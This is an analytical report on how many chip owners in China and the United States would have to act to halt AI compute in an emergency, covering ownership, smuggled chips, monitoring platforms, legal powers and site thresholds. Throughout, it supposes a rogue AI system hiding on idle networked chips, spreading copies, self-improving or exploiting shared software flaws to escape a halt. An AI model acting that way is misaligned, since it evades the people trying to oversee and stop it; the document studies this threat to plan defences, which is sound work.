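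Even finished buildings are often partly empty. About 76 percent of the racks in the new district around Horinger are occupied, and Epoch reduces its estimates for the site accordingly. Satellite images sometimes show whether a building is in use. In December 2025, Epoch's analysts saw snow in the fan openings of some new cooling units at Zhangbei. Warm air from a running unit would have melted the snow, so they concluded those units were off.

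Empty racks do not affect a halt because they contain no chips to stop. If chips are installed but have no customers, and staff have powered them down, a rogue system cannot use them until someone turns them on again. If they are on and connected to a network, they could be an attractive place for a rogue system to hide, since no customer would notice a job running slowly. Idle centers therefore reduce the amount of computing a halt has to interrupt, but they may not reduce the number of people who must be contacted.

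The sites are also widely scattered. China has a national program to concentrate data centers in eight hubs, many in western regions with cheap electricity, but in early 2025 the hubs had only 23 percent of the country's AI computing (174 EFLOPS), according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. A government that checked only the hubs for overlooked centers would miss more than three quarters of the total.

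### Who has the smuggled chips

Smuggled chips may provide more compute than all the Nvidia chips China bought officially. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The officially bought Nvidia chips total about 400,000 H100e. At the median, smuggled chips make up about a third of all compute on the mainland, but the share could be as low as 18 percent or more than half.

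Epoch used two methods to reach its estimate. The first counts chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted from legitimate supply chains, then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, but the result depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a central value of 25 percent that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000 H100e. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

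Smuggled chips seem to leave legitimate channels in a few very large batches. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100e in Epoch's list of cases. If the final buyers were equally concentrated, officials might need to call only a few of them, and some could be platforms they would already be calling. Epoch doesn't know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with Nvidia's official customers.

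Reports from inside China suggest that there were many smaller buyers. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A Chinese maker of electrical appliances ordered 2,400 for $120 million. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in about 466,000 chips. That would be about 230 orders if each were for 2,000 chips, or about 1,550 if each were for 300. One buyer could have placed several orders, so these are upper limits on the number of holders for each order size.

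Some of the chips may not be running. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. CNAS (2025) calculated from the advertised quantities that the sellers had around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. That would be more than half of what Epoch thinks smugglers brought in that year. CNAS warns that the listings are probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips it does not have. Any advertised chips that the sellers did have were in warehouses and not in use.

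The holders also have less reason to hide from Beijing than from Washington, since Epoch notes that selling these chips is not illegal in China. Chinese officials might therefore find buyers whom American investigators cannot, although a company that wants a steady supply still has reason to keep its source secret.

### From eight owners to several hundred

The low count assumes that large companies own as much compute as the evidence allows. At the top of their ranges, the four platforms, Huawei and the three carriers would hold about 1.2 million of the 1.36 million H100e of legal imports and Chinese-made chips, or 88 percent. If they also held 88 percent of the smuggled chips, eight calls would reach 88 percent of all compute on the mainland, so N(80%) would be at most eight.

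The high count assumes that compute is widely spread and that every holder matters:

- The eight large owners remain on the list.
- The five independent developers each own some chips, which makes 13.
- Each of Strider's 250 data centers has a separate owner, which makes 263.
- Smuggled chips went to about 230 further buyers, in lots of 2,000, which makes roughly 490.

With lots of 300, the last step would add 1,550 buyers, for a total of about 1,800. The figure for data centers is probably too high for mid-2024, since it includes planned centers and assumes that no company owns two, but cities have kept building since then. Strider also identified 856 "stakeholder entities" in the construction of Chinese AI data centers, but some of them may not own any chips.

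The low count is an extreme case, because it leaves only about 160,000 H100e of legal and Chinese-made chips for all the local centers, developers, universities and other companies in the country combined. The eight largest owners would together have about 810,000 H100e at the middle of their ranges. They would then own 59 percent of the mainland's compute if their share of smuggled chips matches their share of other chips, and 40 percent if they have no smuggled chips. In the United States, the seven largest owners have at least 76 percent of the country's compute.

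About eight calls, or somewhat more, might therefore be enough to halt half of China's compute. Going further would quickly become impractical unless Beijing could order all the remaining owners to stop at once. If the middle estimate for local centers were split equally among 250 of them, each would have about 1,200 H100e, and calling one would raise the share of compute halted by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

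## Whether China counts as one actor or many

Calling several hundred Chinese chip owners one by one would take too long in an emergency, so a foreign government would probably ask the central leadership in Beijing to order them all to stop. Whether China then counts as one actor depends on whether the count is of those who must consent to a halt or those whose staff must switch the machines off, even if they have no real choice about it. A decision in Beijing could mean that only one party has to consent, but the number who must act would stay the same.

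### The case for one

The Communist Party's central leadership chooses the leaders of every province and the heads of the largest state companies, including the three telecom carriers. It doesn't choose the executives of private platforms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, but those companies rarely defy it. In November 2020, regulators stopped a record share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin.

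China also has a chain of command for emergencies. In February 2025, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national emergency plan that calls for unified command and coordination between higher and lower levels of government (Peking University Institute of Urban Governance, *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线*, 2025).

The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major public security incident. Even before the law existed, the authorities kept most of Xinjiang offline for about ten months after riots there in July 2009. Cutting a data center's connections would isolate a rogue system, although its chips would keep running.

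No Chinese law specifically covers an AI halt. China's planning commission promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on an AI law, according to the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A mandatory safety standard for AI agents was also only at the planning stage. The lack of a specific law would probably not delay the leadership much, since it banned bitcoin mining in 2021 through administrative notices rather than a new statute.

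### The case for many

An order from China's leadership would pass through ministries, provinces and cities before reaching the engineers who would shut down each data center, and any of them could delay it. The political scientist Kenneth Lieberthal called this kind of system "fragmented authoritarianism", because ministries and provinces bargain over how to carry out the leadership's decisions.

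Computing in China developed in a similarly divided way. Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) explains that regions mostly built facilities for themselves, which left many "compute islands" with different standards. Jiangsu province had 284 data centers operating at the end of 2025, according to Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Many probably have few AI chips. Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026) counted 50 data centers finished or under construction in Guizhou.

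Relying on a single actor is also risky because that actor may not answer. In February 2023, after shooting down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense ministers, and Beijing declined. If Beijing also declined a call during an AI emergency, a foreign government would have no practical way to reach the owners separately.

Beijing may also not know where all the chips are. Some legal owners, like the buyers of smuggled chips, may never have told the central government what they have. China is building a national system that could help it find out.

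### What the monitoring platform can do

The national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power is still being tested at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. It displays live data on where AI compute is and how much of it is in use. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, described the monitoring system as the network's "eyes" (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*).

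A connection to such a platform could mean that the owner reports data to it, that the owner accepts jobs from it, or that the platform can switch off the owner's machines. Only the last would let Beijing stop a site without the owner's help.

Most connected compute seems to be at the reporting stage. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives figures from the National Data Administration, which is in charge of the platform. At the end of 2025 the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule jobs on only 110,000 PFLOPS (millions of billions of operations per second), about 7 percent of the national total of 1.59 million. At the 16-bit precision the agency uses, that equals about 110,000 H100s.

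Even where the platform can schedule jobs, it may be able to cancel only the ones it sent. An owner that rents out a tenth of its chips through the platform could keep running its own work on the other nine tenths.

Documents from two cities show what compute owners agree to when they connect to a local platform. In *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Municipal Data Bureau invites owners to apply, and they must promise to connect, report the type and scale of their compute, and provide a stable service. The Xiamen Computing Power Scheduling Service Platform's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) sets out how owners report their figures daily. Daily reports would help officials draw up a list of owners before an emergency, but they could be many hours out of date during one.

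A city platform can also manage only a small share of its city's compute. Shanghai's platform managed nearly 20,000 of the city's more than 120,000 PFLOPS of AI compute, or about 17 percent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026).

### How much the platform covers

The platform's coverage has fallen as China has added chips. CGTN (2026) reported that the platform had connected 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS, about 72 percent, by the end of March 2026. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the National Data Administration's next figures, which put 1.45 million of 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 59 percent, within its monitoring scope at the end of July.

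In those four months the national total grew by 570,000 PFLOPS and the monitored part by 80,000. Unmonitored compute nearly doubled, from 510,000 to a million PFLOPS. Some of that increase may come from delays in connecting new sites, in which case coverage could recover. But a government that needed a halt in July would have had to find the equivalent of a million H100s by other means. If the official total also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, the platform covered slightly less than half of the compute in the country.

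Some of the unmonitored chips are in China's main computing regions rather than in remote provinces. Gao and Xiang report that more than 85 percent of AI compute was in the eight national hubs and three newer development zones. That is at least 2.08 million PFLOPS, so at least 630,000 PFLOPS in those areas was outside the platform's scope.

People's Posts and Telecommunications News put the hubs' share of national compute at 23 percent in early 2025, and CGTN puts it above 80 percent by March 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile because, if both used the same definition, compute outside the hubs would have shrunk by at least a third while the national total more than doubled. Officials have probably widened the definition of a hub, perhaps from designated clusters to the regions around them.

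### More than one central list

The industry ministry (MIIT) has its own system. In September 2026 it announced that China had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the National Data Administration had put its own coverage at 59 percent. MIIT may have been describing a separate network, or it may have meant that every region takes part, even if many owners don't.

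MIIT's network is supposed to have one national node and others for regions and industries. The plan for building these nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, gives each one six core systems. The systems register chips, assign identifiers to them, connect providers, match providers with users, monitor operations in real time and protect the network. None of the six is for switching off a provider's machines.

The network is also meant to serve a market. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* calls for a market-led effort promoted by the government, and aims to connect "public" compute across the country by 2028. Public compute presumably excludes chips that a company such as ByteDance keeps for its own use. Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* reports a target of connecting all 31 provincial-level regions by the same year.

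Some executives also want users to stay in charge. In China Securities Journal (2026), Fang Lei, whose company sells computing capacity, argued that users should decide how to divide their work among cloud companies, because users care most about the cost. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told the newspaper that the solution was for companies to make good use of their own compute.

Huanqiu reports that a separate supercomputing network links more than 30 major centers. In an emergency, Beijing would therefore have to combine several lists of chips, and someone would still have to call the owners.

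### The 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

China has tried to shut down an entire computing industry once before. In 2021 it banned bitcoin mining, when it had more of it than any other country.

| Date in 2021 | Who acted | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Inner Mongolia | Proposed closing all mines by the end of April to save energy |
| 21 May | A State Council committee on financial stability | Called for a crackdown on mining and trading |
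| 9 June | Qinghai, and Changji prefecture in Xinjiang | Qinghai ordered mines to close; Changji told mines in one industrial zone to stop the same day |
| 18 June | Sichuan | Told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines by 20 June |
| 24 September | The planning commission and ten other central bodies | Published a national notice banning new mines and phasing out existing ones |

The committee's statement on 21 May did not list the mines or set a deadline. Provinces and prefectures turned it into orders, which took Sichuan four weeks. Once Sichuan had named the mines, it gave the power companies only two days to cut them off. Most of the time went into deciding what to do and finding the mines.

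Power companies mattered because they could identify a mine from its electricity use and shut it down without its owner's help. The September notice barred them from supplying mining companies under any pretext. It also banned private lines that would let new mines bypass the public grid.

The best-known estimates of the result come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. They put China's share of world mining at about 75 percent in September 2019 and 44 percent in May 2021, just before the main crackdown. The estimate fell to zero for July and August, then rose to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022.

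The figure of zero was probably wrong. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which combine many miners' work, and only some pools shared their data. A miner could appear to be abroad by connecting through a foreign proxy server. The researchers doubted that so much mining could have restarted within a month, and thought it more likely that many miners had stayed in China and hidden their location all summer.

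Even so, most Chinese mines seem to have stopped at first. Cambridge found that the bitcoin network's total computing power fell by 38 percent in June 2021. Proxies can hide a mine's location, but they don't reduce that total. If the entire drop was in China, about 86 percent of Chinese mining stopped.

Bitcoin mining continued in China despite the ban. Reuters, citing the data service Hashrate Index, reported in November 2025 that China again had about 14 percent of the world's mining. Some local officials had protected miners even before the ban. In 2023, a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for corruption and for abusing his power to support a mining company.

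The ban therefore supports counting China either as one actor or as many. Beijing did not need the miners' consent, and no province openly refused. But the ban took weeks to reach most of the mines and never reached all of them. An emergency halt would have to work much faster, although the leadership would presumably treat it as more urgent than the bitcoin ban.

### Why AI sites should be easier to stop

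China has few very large AI sites. It had 42 clusters with 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *中国のAI演算能力規模が世界2位に 報告書* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* gives an official count of 52 by the end of June 2026, which is only twice the number of mines on Sichuan's list.

One of the newest clusters, in Zhengzhou, has 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. Officials could easily find it. It may not be frontier-scale, though, because most Chinese accelerators are considerably slower than an H100.

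A large AI site is also harder to hide or move than a cryptocurrency mine. Miners can run their machines in a shed beside a small hydroelectric dam with only a slow internet connection. An AI training cluster needs fast links between thousands of chips and large cooling systems, which are often visible by satellite. In 2021, miners had weeks to pack up their machines and ship them abroad. Nobody could do the same with a site like Horinger during a halt lasting a few days.

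Stopping the 52 large sites might still leave much of China's compute running. If each had only 10,000 of Huawei's 910B chips, they would total about 177,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the mainland's compute. The real figure must be higher, since Horinger alone has 81,000 H100e, but the official count doesn't show how much higher. A rogue system might also need only a few servers in an office, which are as easy to hide as a small bitcoin mine.

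Local governments also have more to lose from stopping AI than they did from closing mines. Chongqing, for example, aims to have 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable AI compute by 2027, according to the municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). A halt of a few days would not threaten that target, but provinces would have more reason to resist if they suspected the halt would become permanent.

Power companies may be less useful than they were in 2021. Large data centers have backup generators, and some AI sites now have the kind of private power line that the September notice banned for new mines. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* describes a 360-megawatt wind and solar project that supplies a computing cluster without using the public grid. The project delivers more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average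 of about 80 megawatts, so the cluster probably needs other power too. Beijing could order the project's operator, a subsidiary of the state-owned power company Huadian, to disconnect the line, but Huadian would then be one more company that has to act.

### Whether one order would be enough in Washington

An American president has no clear power to order every large chip owner to stop. Even the two bills before Congress would cover only companies that develop or operate AI models.

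Older U.S. emergency laws are poorly suited to ordering a compute halt. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies' production and allocate materials for national defense, but officials have mostly used it to get goods made sooner. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so it usually wouldn't apply to an American company's own model running on American chips. The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, but it is doubtful that a data center counts as such a facility or that a rogue AI system counts as such a threat.

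A president could give the order anyway. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A judge ruled against Truman three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed in June. If companies obeyed first and sued afterward, a halt of a few days could be over before a court ruled on it. But a company whose lawyers expected to win might refuse, so the government would still need each owner's cooperation.

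With a clear law, one order could replace the owners' consent, but the owners would still have to carry it out. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Only the agency had to decide, but the crews of about 4,500 aircraft had to act. The airspace was clear in about two and a half hours, largely because controllers already had radio contact with most of the pilots. The US government has no equivalent link to the people who run data centers.

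This difference between the countries also matters if Beijing is the one asking for a halt. Beijing would have to persuade the White House, which would then have to persuade the American companies.

### Those who must agree and those who must act

The table shows how many parties are needed to halt large-scale compute in each country under the laws in force at the start of December 2026. It uses the ownership estimates for the eight largest owners in China and the seven largest in the United States.

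| Country | Must agree | Must act | Compute reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 8 or somewhat more | About half of the compute on the mainland |
| United States | 7 | 7 | At least 76 percent of the compute in the country |

The Chinese figures assume that Beijing answers the call and that its order reaches the owners without delay. The count excludes the officials who would pass the order on, because they do not control the chips. If Congress gave the president power over chip owners, the American figures would become one and seven. Stopping nearly all the compute on the mainland would raise the number who must act in China to between about 490 and 1,800, but a foreign government would still have to persuade only Beijing.

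## How much compute may be left running

The number of owners a halt must reach depends mainly on how much compute may keep running. To stop only the sites with more than 500,000 H100e, officials would have to reach about five companies in the United States and none in China. To stop every site with more than 10,000 H100e, they would have to reach several dozen companies in the United States alone.

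### A database of sites

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is the best basis for such a count because it estimates the compute at each site. The November 2026 copy covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. A site is one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that run AI chips and share a chip owner or an operator. The buildings may not be networked together, so a site with 100,000 H100e may not be a single cluster that can train one model. Several companies may also own chips at the same site.

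Epoch AI makes most of these estimates from outside the buildings. According to its *Methodology*, analysts count cooling units on satellite images, work out how much computing equipment the units could cool, and then infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

In November, Epoch's database covered an estimated 45 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, 100 megawatts supports about 124,000 H100 equivalents, so even a frontier-scale site could be small enough for Epoch to miss.

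### American owners by largest site

The table shows each owner's largest American site in mid-2026, using data Epoch AI published on 11 June. The figures in the last column were projections at the time.

| Owner | Largest site | H100e by 11 June | Projected H100e by 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 | no change |
| Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 | 820,000 |
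| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 560,000 | 1.1 million |
| Oracle | Abilene, Texas | 510,000 | no change |
| Microsoft | Fairwater, Wisconsin | 450,000 | 740,000 (at Fairwater, Atlanta) |
| Google | Pryor, Oklahoma | 310,000 | no change |
| CoreWeave | Denton, Texas | 130,000 | 250,000 |
| Fluidstack | Lake Mariner, New York | 110,000 | no change |
| Not named | STACK NVA02, Virginia | 61,000 | no change |

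Five owners appear at first to have a site of at least 500,000 H100e, and eight appear to have one of at least 100,000, but neither count is quite right.

Only four of the five had reached 500,000 H100e by 11 June. The fifth, Microsoft, is included because Epoch AI expected its Atlanta site to double in size three days later. Oracle's Abilene site is above the threshold by only 2 percent, well within the margin of error. For sites that have not held the size record, Epoch AI expects the true figure to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate 80 percent of the time, so Abilene could easily have had 340,000 H100e or 765,000.

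Projections can also be off by months. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100e on 21 June, but its log of changes to the database, *AI data centers updates*, dates that increase to 19 October. By November all five owners had a site with more than 750,000 H100e, so five is a reasonable count for the second half of 2026.

Fluidstack should come off the list of owners at the 100,000 H100e threshold, because the June entry for Lake Mariner combined two owners' chips, which Epoch has since separated. Globaia's September copy of the data lists about 72,000 H100e there for Core42. The change log lists 59,000 until the end of October for the other part, now called Anthropic Lake Mariner. The seven remaining owners are also the seven companies that own the most chips overall.

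One or two owners beyond these seven may also qualify. Epoch projected that the Anthropic part of Lake Mariner would grow to 293,000 H100e on 31 October. If that happened on time, either Fluidstack or Anthropic, whichever owns those chips, is now an eighth owner. Tesla is not in the June data, but it reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in 2025 and would qualify if most of that is at one site.

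Sites without a named owner do not increase the number of actors officials must reach at this threshold. The largest such site running in the United States in June, the STACK site in Virginia, would have been below 100,000 H100e even at 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate. The much larger QTS campus in Cedar Rapids was still empty. On 30 October Epoch named Meta as the owner of the chips there, though it labels this speculative. If Epoch is right, officials would have to stop one more site but would not need to contact another company.

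Lowering the threshold to 50,000 H100e adds four owners: the owner of the chips in the Anthropic part of Lake Mariner, the unnamed owner at the STACK site, Core42, and Nebius, which has 57,000 H100e in New Jersey that Microsoft probably uses. The new total of eleven is probably too low, since a site of this size needs only about 40 megawatts.

### How Google falls below the threshold

An order to shut down every site above 500,000 H100e would not have applied to Google, the world's largest chip owner. In the June data, Google had about 1.7 million H100e running at 13 American sites, more than any other company, but no more than 310,000 at any one site.

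Google's place on the list also depends on what counts as one site. *Data Centers 2026*, Data Center Richness' survey of the largest campuses, treats Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio, as one cluster because companies increasingly train models across several campuses. Epoch AI's June figures for Columbus, New Albany and nearby Lancaster add up to about 520,000 H100e, which would have put Google above the threshold if the three counted as one site. By November, Google's Pryor site was above the threshold on its own, at 637,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate.

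A high threshold also leaves a lot of compute running. In the June data, about 7.2 million H100e were running in the United States. The four sites above 500,000 H100e had 2.5 million of them, so stopping only those sites would have left 65 percent running. Stopping the 22 sites above 100,000, apart from Lake Mariner, would have left 12 percent. Both percentages exclude compute that Epoch had not found, and at the end of March its data covered only about 26 percent of the world total.

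Officials would have to call the same seven companies whether they wanted to stop only those 22 sites or everything the seven own, which is at least 76 percent of American compute. Stopping only the 22 sites would cause less disruption.

### Chinese sites

China has one known site above 100,000 H100e, and the owner of its chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site, a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the data center company VNET, has 123,000 H100e. Epoch thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but it listed VNET as their owner until 30 October. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, is the largest Chinese site with a confirmed owner.

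The figure of 123,000 may also be too high, because Epoch AI assumes that every chip at the campus is a Huawei 910C. It assumed the same about Huawei's site in Wuhu until 6 November, when it switched to a mix of chips and cut its estimate from 97,000 H100e to 53,000. A proportional cut would put the VNET campus at about 67,000. The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site fell even more, from 130,000 H100e in the June data to 32,000 on Epoch AI's page from July.

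In China, only ByteDance (if it owns the VNET chips) and Huawei appear to have a site above 50,000 H100e. A site in Ulanqab that Epoch calls Envision Galaxy is just below, at 48,000. There could also be a state-owned site above 50,000. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans for a center in Xinjiang that would have about 80,500 H100 and H200 chips (about 80,500 H100e) if anyone obtained the chips and built it.

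Epoch covers too little of China to settle the count. The VNET, Horinger, Wuhu, Envision and Zhangbei sites together have about 337,000 H100e, or a sixth of the compute on the mainland.

### What could run on the rest

Compute that stays on could train a new model or run copies of an existing one. Suppose that training a frontier model takes 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and that each H100e performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice. The table shows how long the remaining chips would take to train such a model and how many copies of a large model they could hold.

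| Compute left on | Time to train a frontier model | Copies of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 58 days | 31,250 |
| 100,000 H100e | 289 days | 6,250 |
| 10,000 H100e | 7.9 years | 625 |
| 16 H100e | about 5,000 years | 1 |

The last column gives the number of copies of a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each. Such a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could just hold it. Operators usually install H100s in servers of eight, so one copy needs two servers, or 16 chips. Dividing 10,000 chips by 16 gives 625 copies.

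Each copy can work on many tasks at once. The 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 for the text and intermediate results of the tasks in progress. If each task needs 5 gigabytes, one copy can run 56 AI agents, and 625 copies can run 35,000.

Each of those agents would write quickly, at about 16 words a second. To produce the next token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word), the chips must read nearly everything in their memory once. Sixteen H100s can read about 54,000 gigabytes a second, so they could do this at most 42 times a second. The estimate of 16 words assumes they run at half that speed.

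Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so the true number of copies could be quite different. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double the estimate to 1,250, while a model ten times as large would reduce it to about 60.

The number of copies that could run also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's H20s have a lot of memory for their speed, so 10,000 H100e of them (about 67,000 chips) could hold more than 4,000 copies at 16 chips per copy, though each would probably run more slowly.

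In an emergency lasting days, nobody could train a frontier model from scratch on a site with less than 500,000 H100e, but over several months, smaller clusters can train capable models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs. By most accounts these were A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which would equal only about 8,000 H100e.

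More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If these accelerators are about as fast as Huawei's 910B or 910C, together they equal 17,000 to 38,000 H100e. The newsletter leaves open whether the claim is plausible.

A rogue system could also modify an existing model instead of training a new one. A run of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the full training run, would take about three days on 10,000 H100e. A long halt would therefore need a lower threshold than a short one, but even a short halt may need a low threshold if the system can improve itself.

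### Thresholds in proposals for a halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives no figure for how much compute may stay on. It distinguishes between restricting training, post-training (further training of a finished model) and inference. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments would need to focus on inference if dangerous systems already exist. The threshold would then fall from the size of cluster needed to train a model to the size needed to run it.

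The draft treaty that the same researchers later helped write has a threshold of 16 H100e. This is at about that level, because 16 H100e are enough for one copy of a trillion-parameter model on the assumptions above. Under the treaty, governments would locate the chips long before an emergency. A government starting from nothing could not find every group of 17 chips in a few days.

Barnett and colleagues also grade the preparations by how ready the technology is. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspecting data centers or setting compute thresholds. Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers would take significant effort. It would leave fewer landlords to call, though not necessarily fewer chip owners. Chips that report their own location or enforce rules on their use are much further off and get the lowest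 grade.

The paper's appendix on emergencies suggests tracing a rogue system to its hardware, for example through its internet address. Officials could then stop a few sites and leave the rest running. But the paper says tracing could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

They also propose slowing the system's spread, for example by having cloud companies verify customers' identities. That could keep the number of sites small while officials search. If it fails, their last resorts include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. They present these measures as subjects for research, and it is unclear whether the measures would work.

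### The chance that every owner complies

A longer list of owners makes a complete halt less likely even if each owner is reliable. Suppose that each of N owners stops its chips in time with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them do is

p^N

If each owner independently complies with probability 0.95, the probability that all seven owners on a short list comply is 0.70. It falls to 0.21 with 30 owners and is practically zero with 490, the lower estimate for a near-total halt in China. For 30 owners to reach 0.70, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.988. The 0.95 is illustrative, since no government has tested how owners would respond.

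Having a second party to call at each site makes it much more likely that all the chips can be stopped. If the landlord could stop the chips in 80 percent of the cases where the owner fails, the probability of stopping any one owner's chips would rise from 0.95 to 0.99, and the probability of stopping all 30 owners' chips would rise from 0.21 to 0.74.

Owners' decisions would not be independent. Their lawyers might all doubt the same order, or the rogue system might exploit the same flaw in software that many of them use. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that such a problem stops everyone from complying, and each owner still has a 95 percent chance of complying overall. The probability that all 30 comply rises to 0.39, because more of the failures happen together. But there is a 2 percent chance that nobody complies, which would be almost impossible if the owners were independent.

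The owners also differ in size. Google had almost 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's claim implies a ceiling of 57,000 for each small neocloud, so 20 of them would have at most 1.14 million. If Google refused to halt, more than four times as much compute would stay on as if all 20 neoclouds refused.

If each owner has a 5 percent chance of failing to halt its compute, the average share of compute left running is 5 percent, whether there are seven owners or 30. A government that mainly wants to reduce the number of copies should therefore focus on the largest owners. A government that fears even one surviving copy has to take a cloud company with 20 servers as seriously as Google, so the number of owners matters most to it.

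### Estimated counts

The table gives the number of chip owners who must act to stop every site above each threshold. "Data" means a count from Epoch's site estimates, "arithmetic" means a calculation from published figures and stated assumptions, and "judgment" means a rough guess.

| Sites to stop | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Above 500,000 H100e | 5 in mid-2026, 6 by November (data) | 0 (data) |
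| Above 100,000 H100e | 7, possibly 8 or 9 (data) | 1, possibly 0 or 2 (data) |
| Above 50,000 H100e | 11–20 (judgment) | 2–5 (judgment) |
| Above 10,000 H100e | 24–67 (arithmetic) | 8–30 (judgment) |
| Above 16 H100e | thousands (judgment) | 490–1,800 (arithmetic) |

The American range at 10,000 H100e assumes that owners outside the seven largest have 0.5 to 1.8 million H100e in total and 30,000 each on average. That gives 17 to 60 owners in addition to the seven. A higher average would mean fewer owners.

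China's count at 100,000 would be zero if Epoch AI has overestimated the VNET campus. It would be two if the estimate is right and Horinger's next building opens in late December, as Epoch expects.

The guess for China at the 10,000 H100e threshold starts from the official count of 52 clusters with at least 10,000 accelerators. Many of these are too small, because reaching 10,000 H100e takes about 13,000 of Huawei's 910C chips or 29,000 of its 910Bs. Several clusters may also have the same owner. One of the smaller clusters, with 10,000 Zhenwu chips, belongs to China Telecom, not Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba launches data center with 10,000 of its own chips*. It has only about 1,500 H100e but can still run models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

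## How fast the number of actors is changing

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 to 71 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Although ownership became more concentrated, the number of American companies known to have a site of at least 100,000 H100e rose from one to six over much the same period.

Total compute grew so fast that a company could lose share and still expand a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so it grew from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million. If the hyperscalers already had at least 63 percent at the start of the year, everyone else had at most 2.5 million H100e. By the end of the year, everyone else had about 5.8 million.

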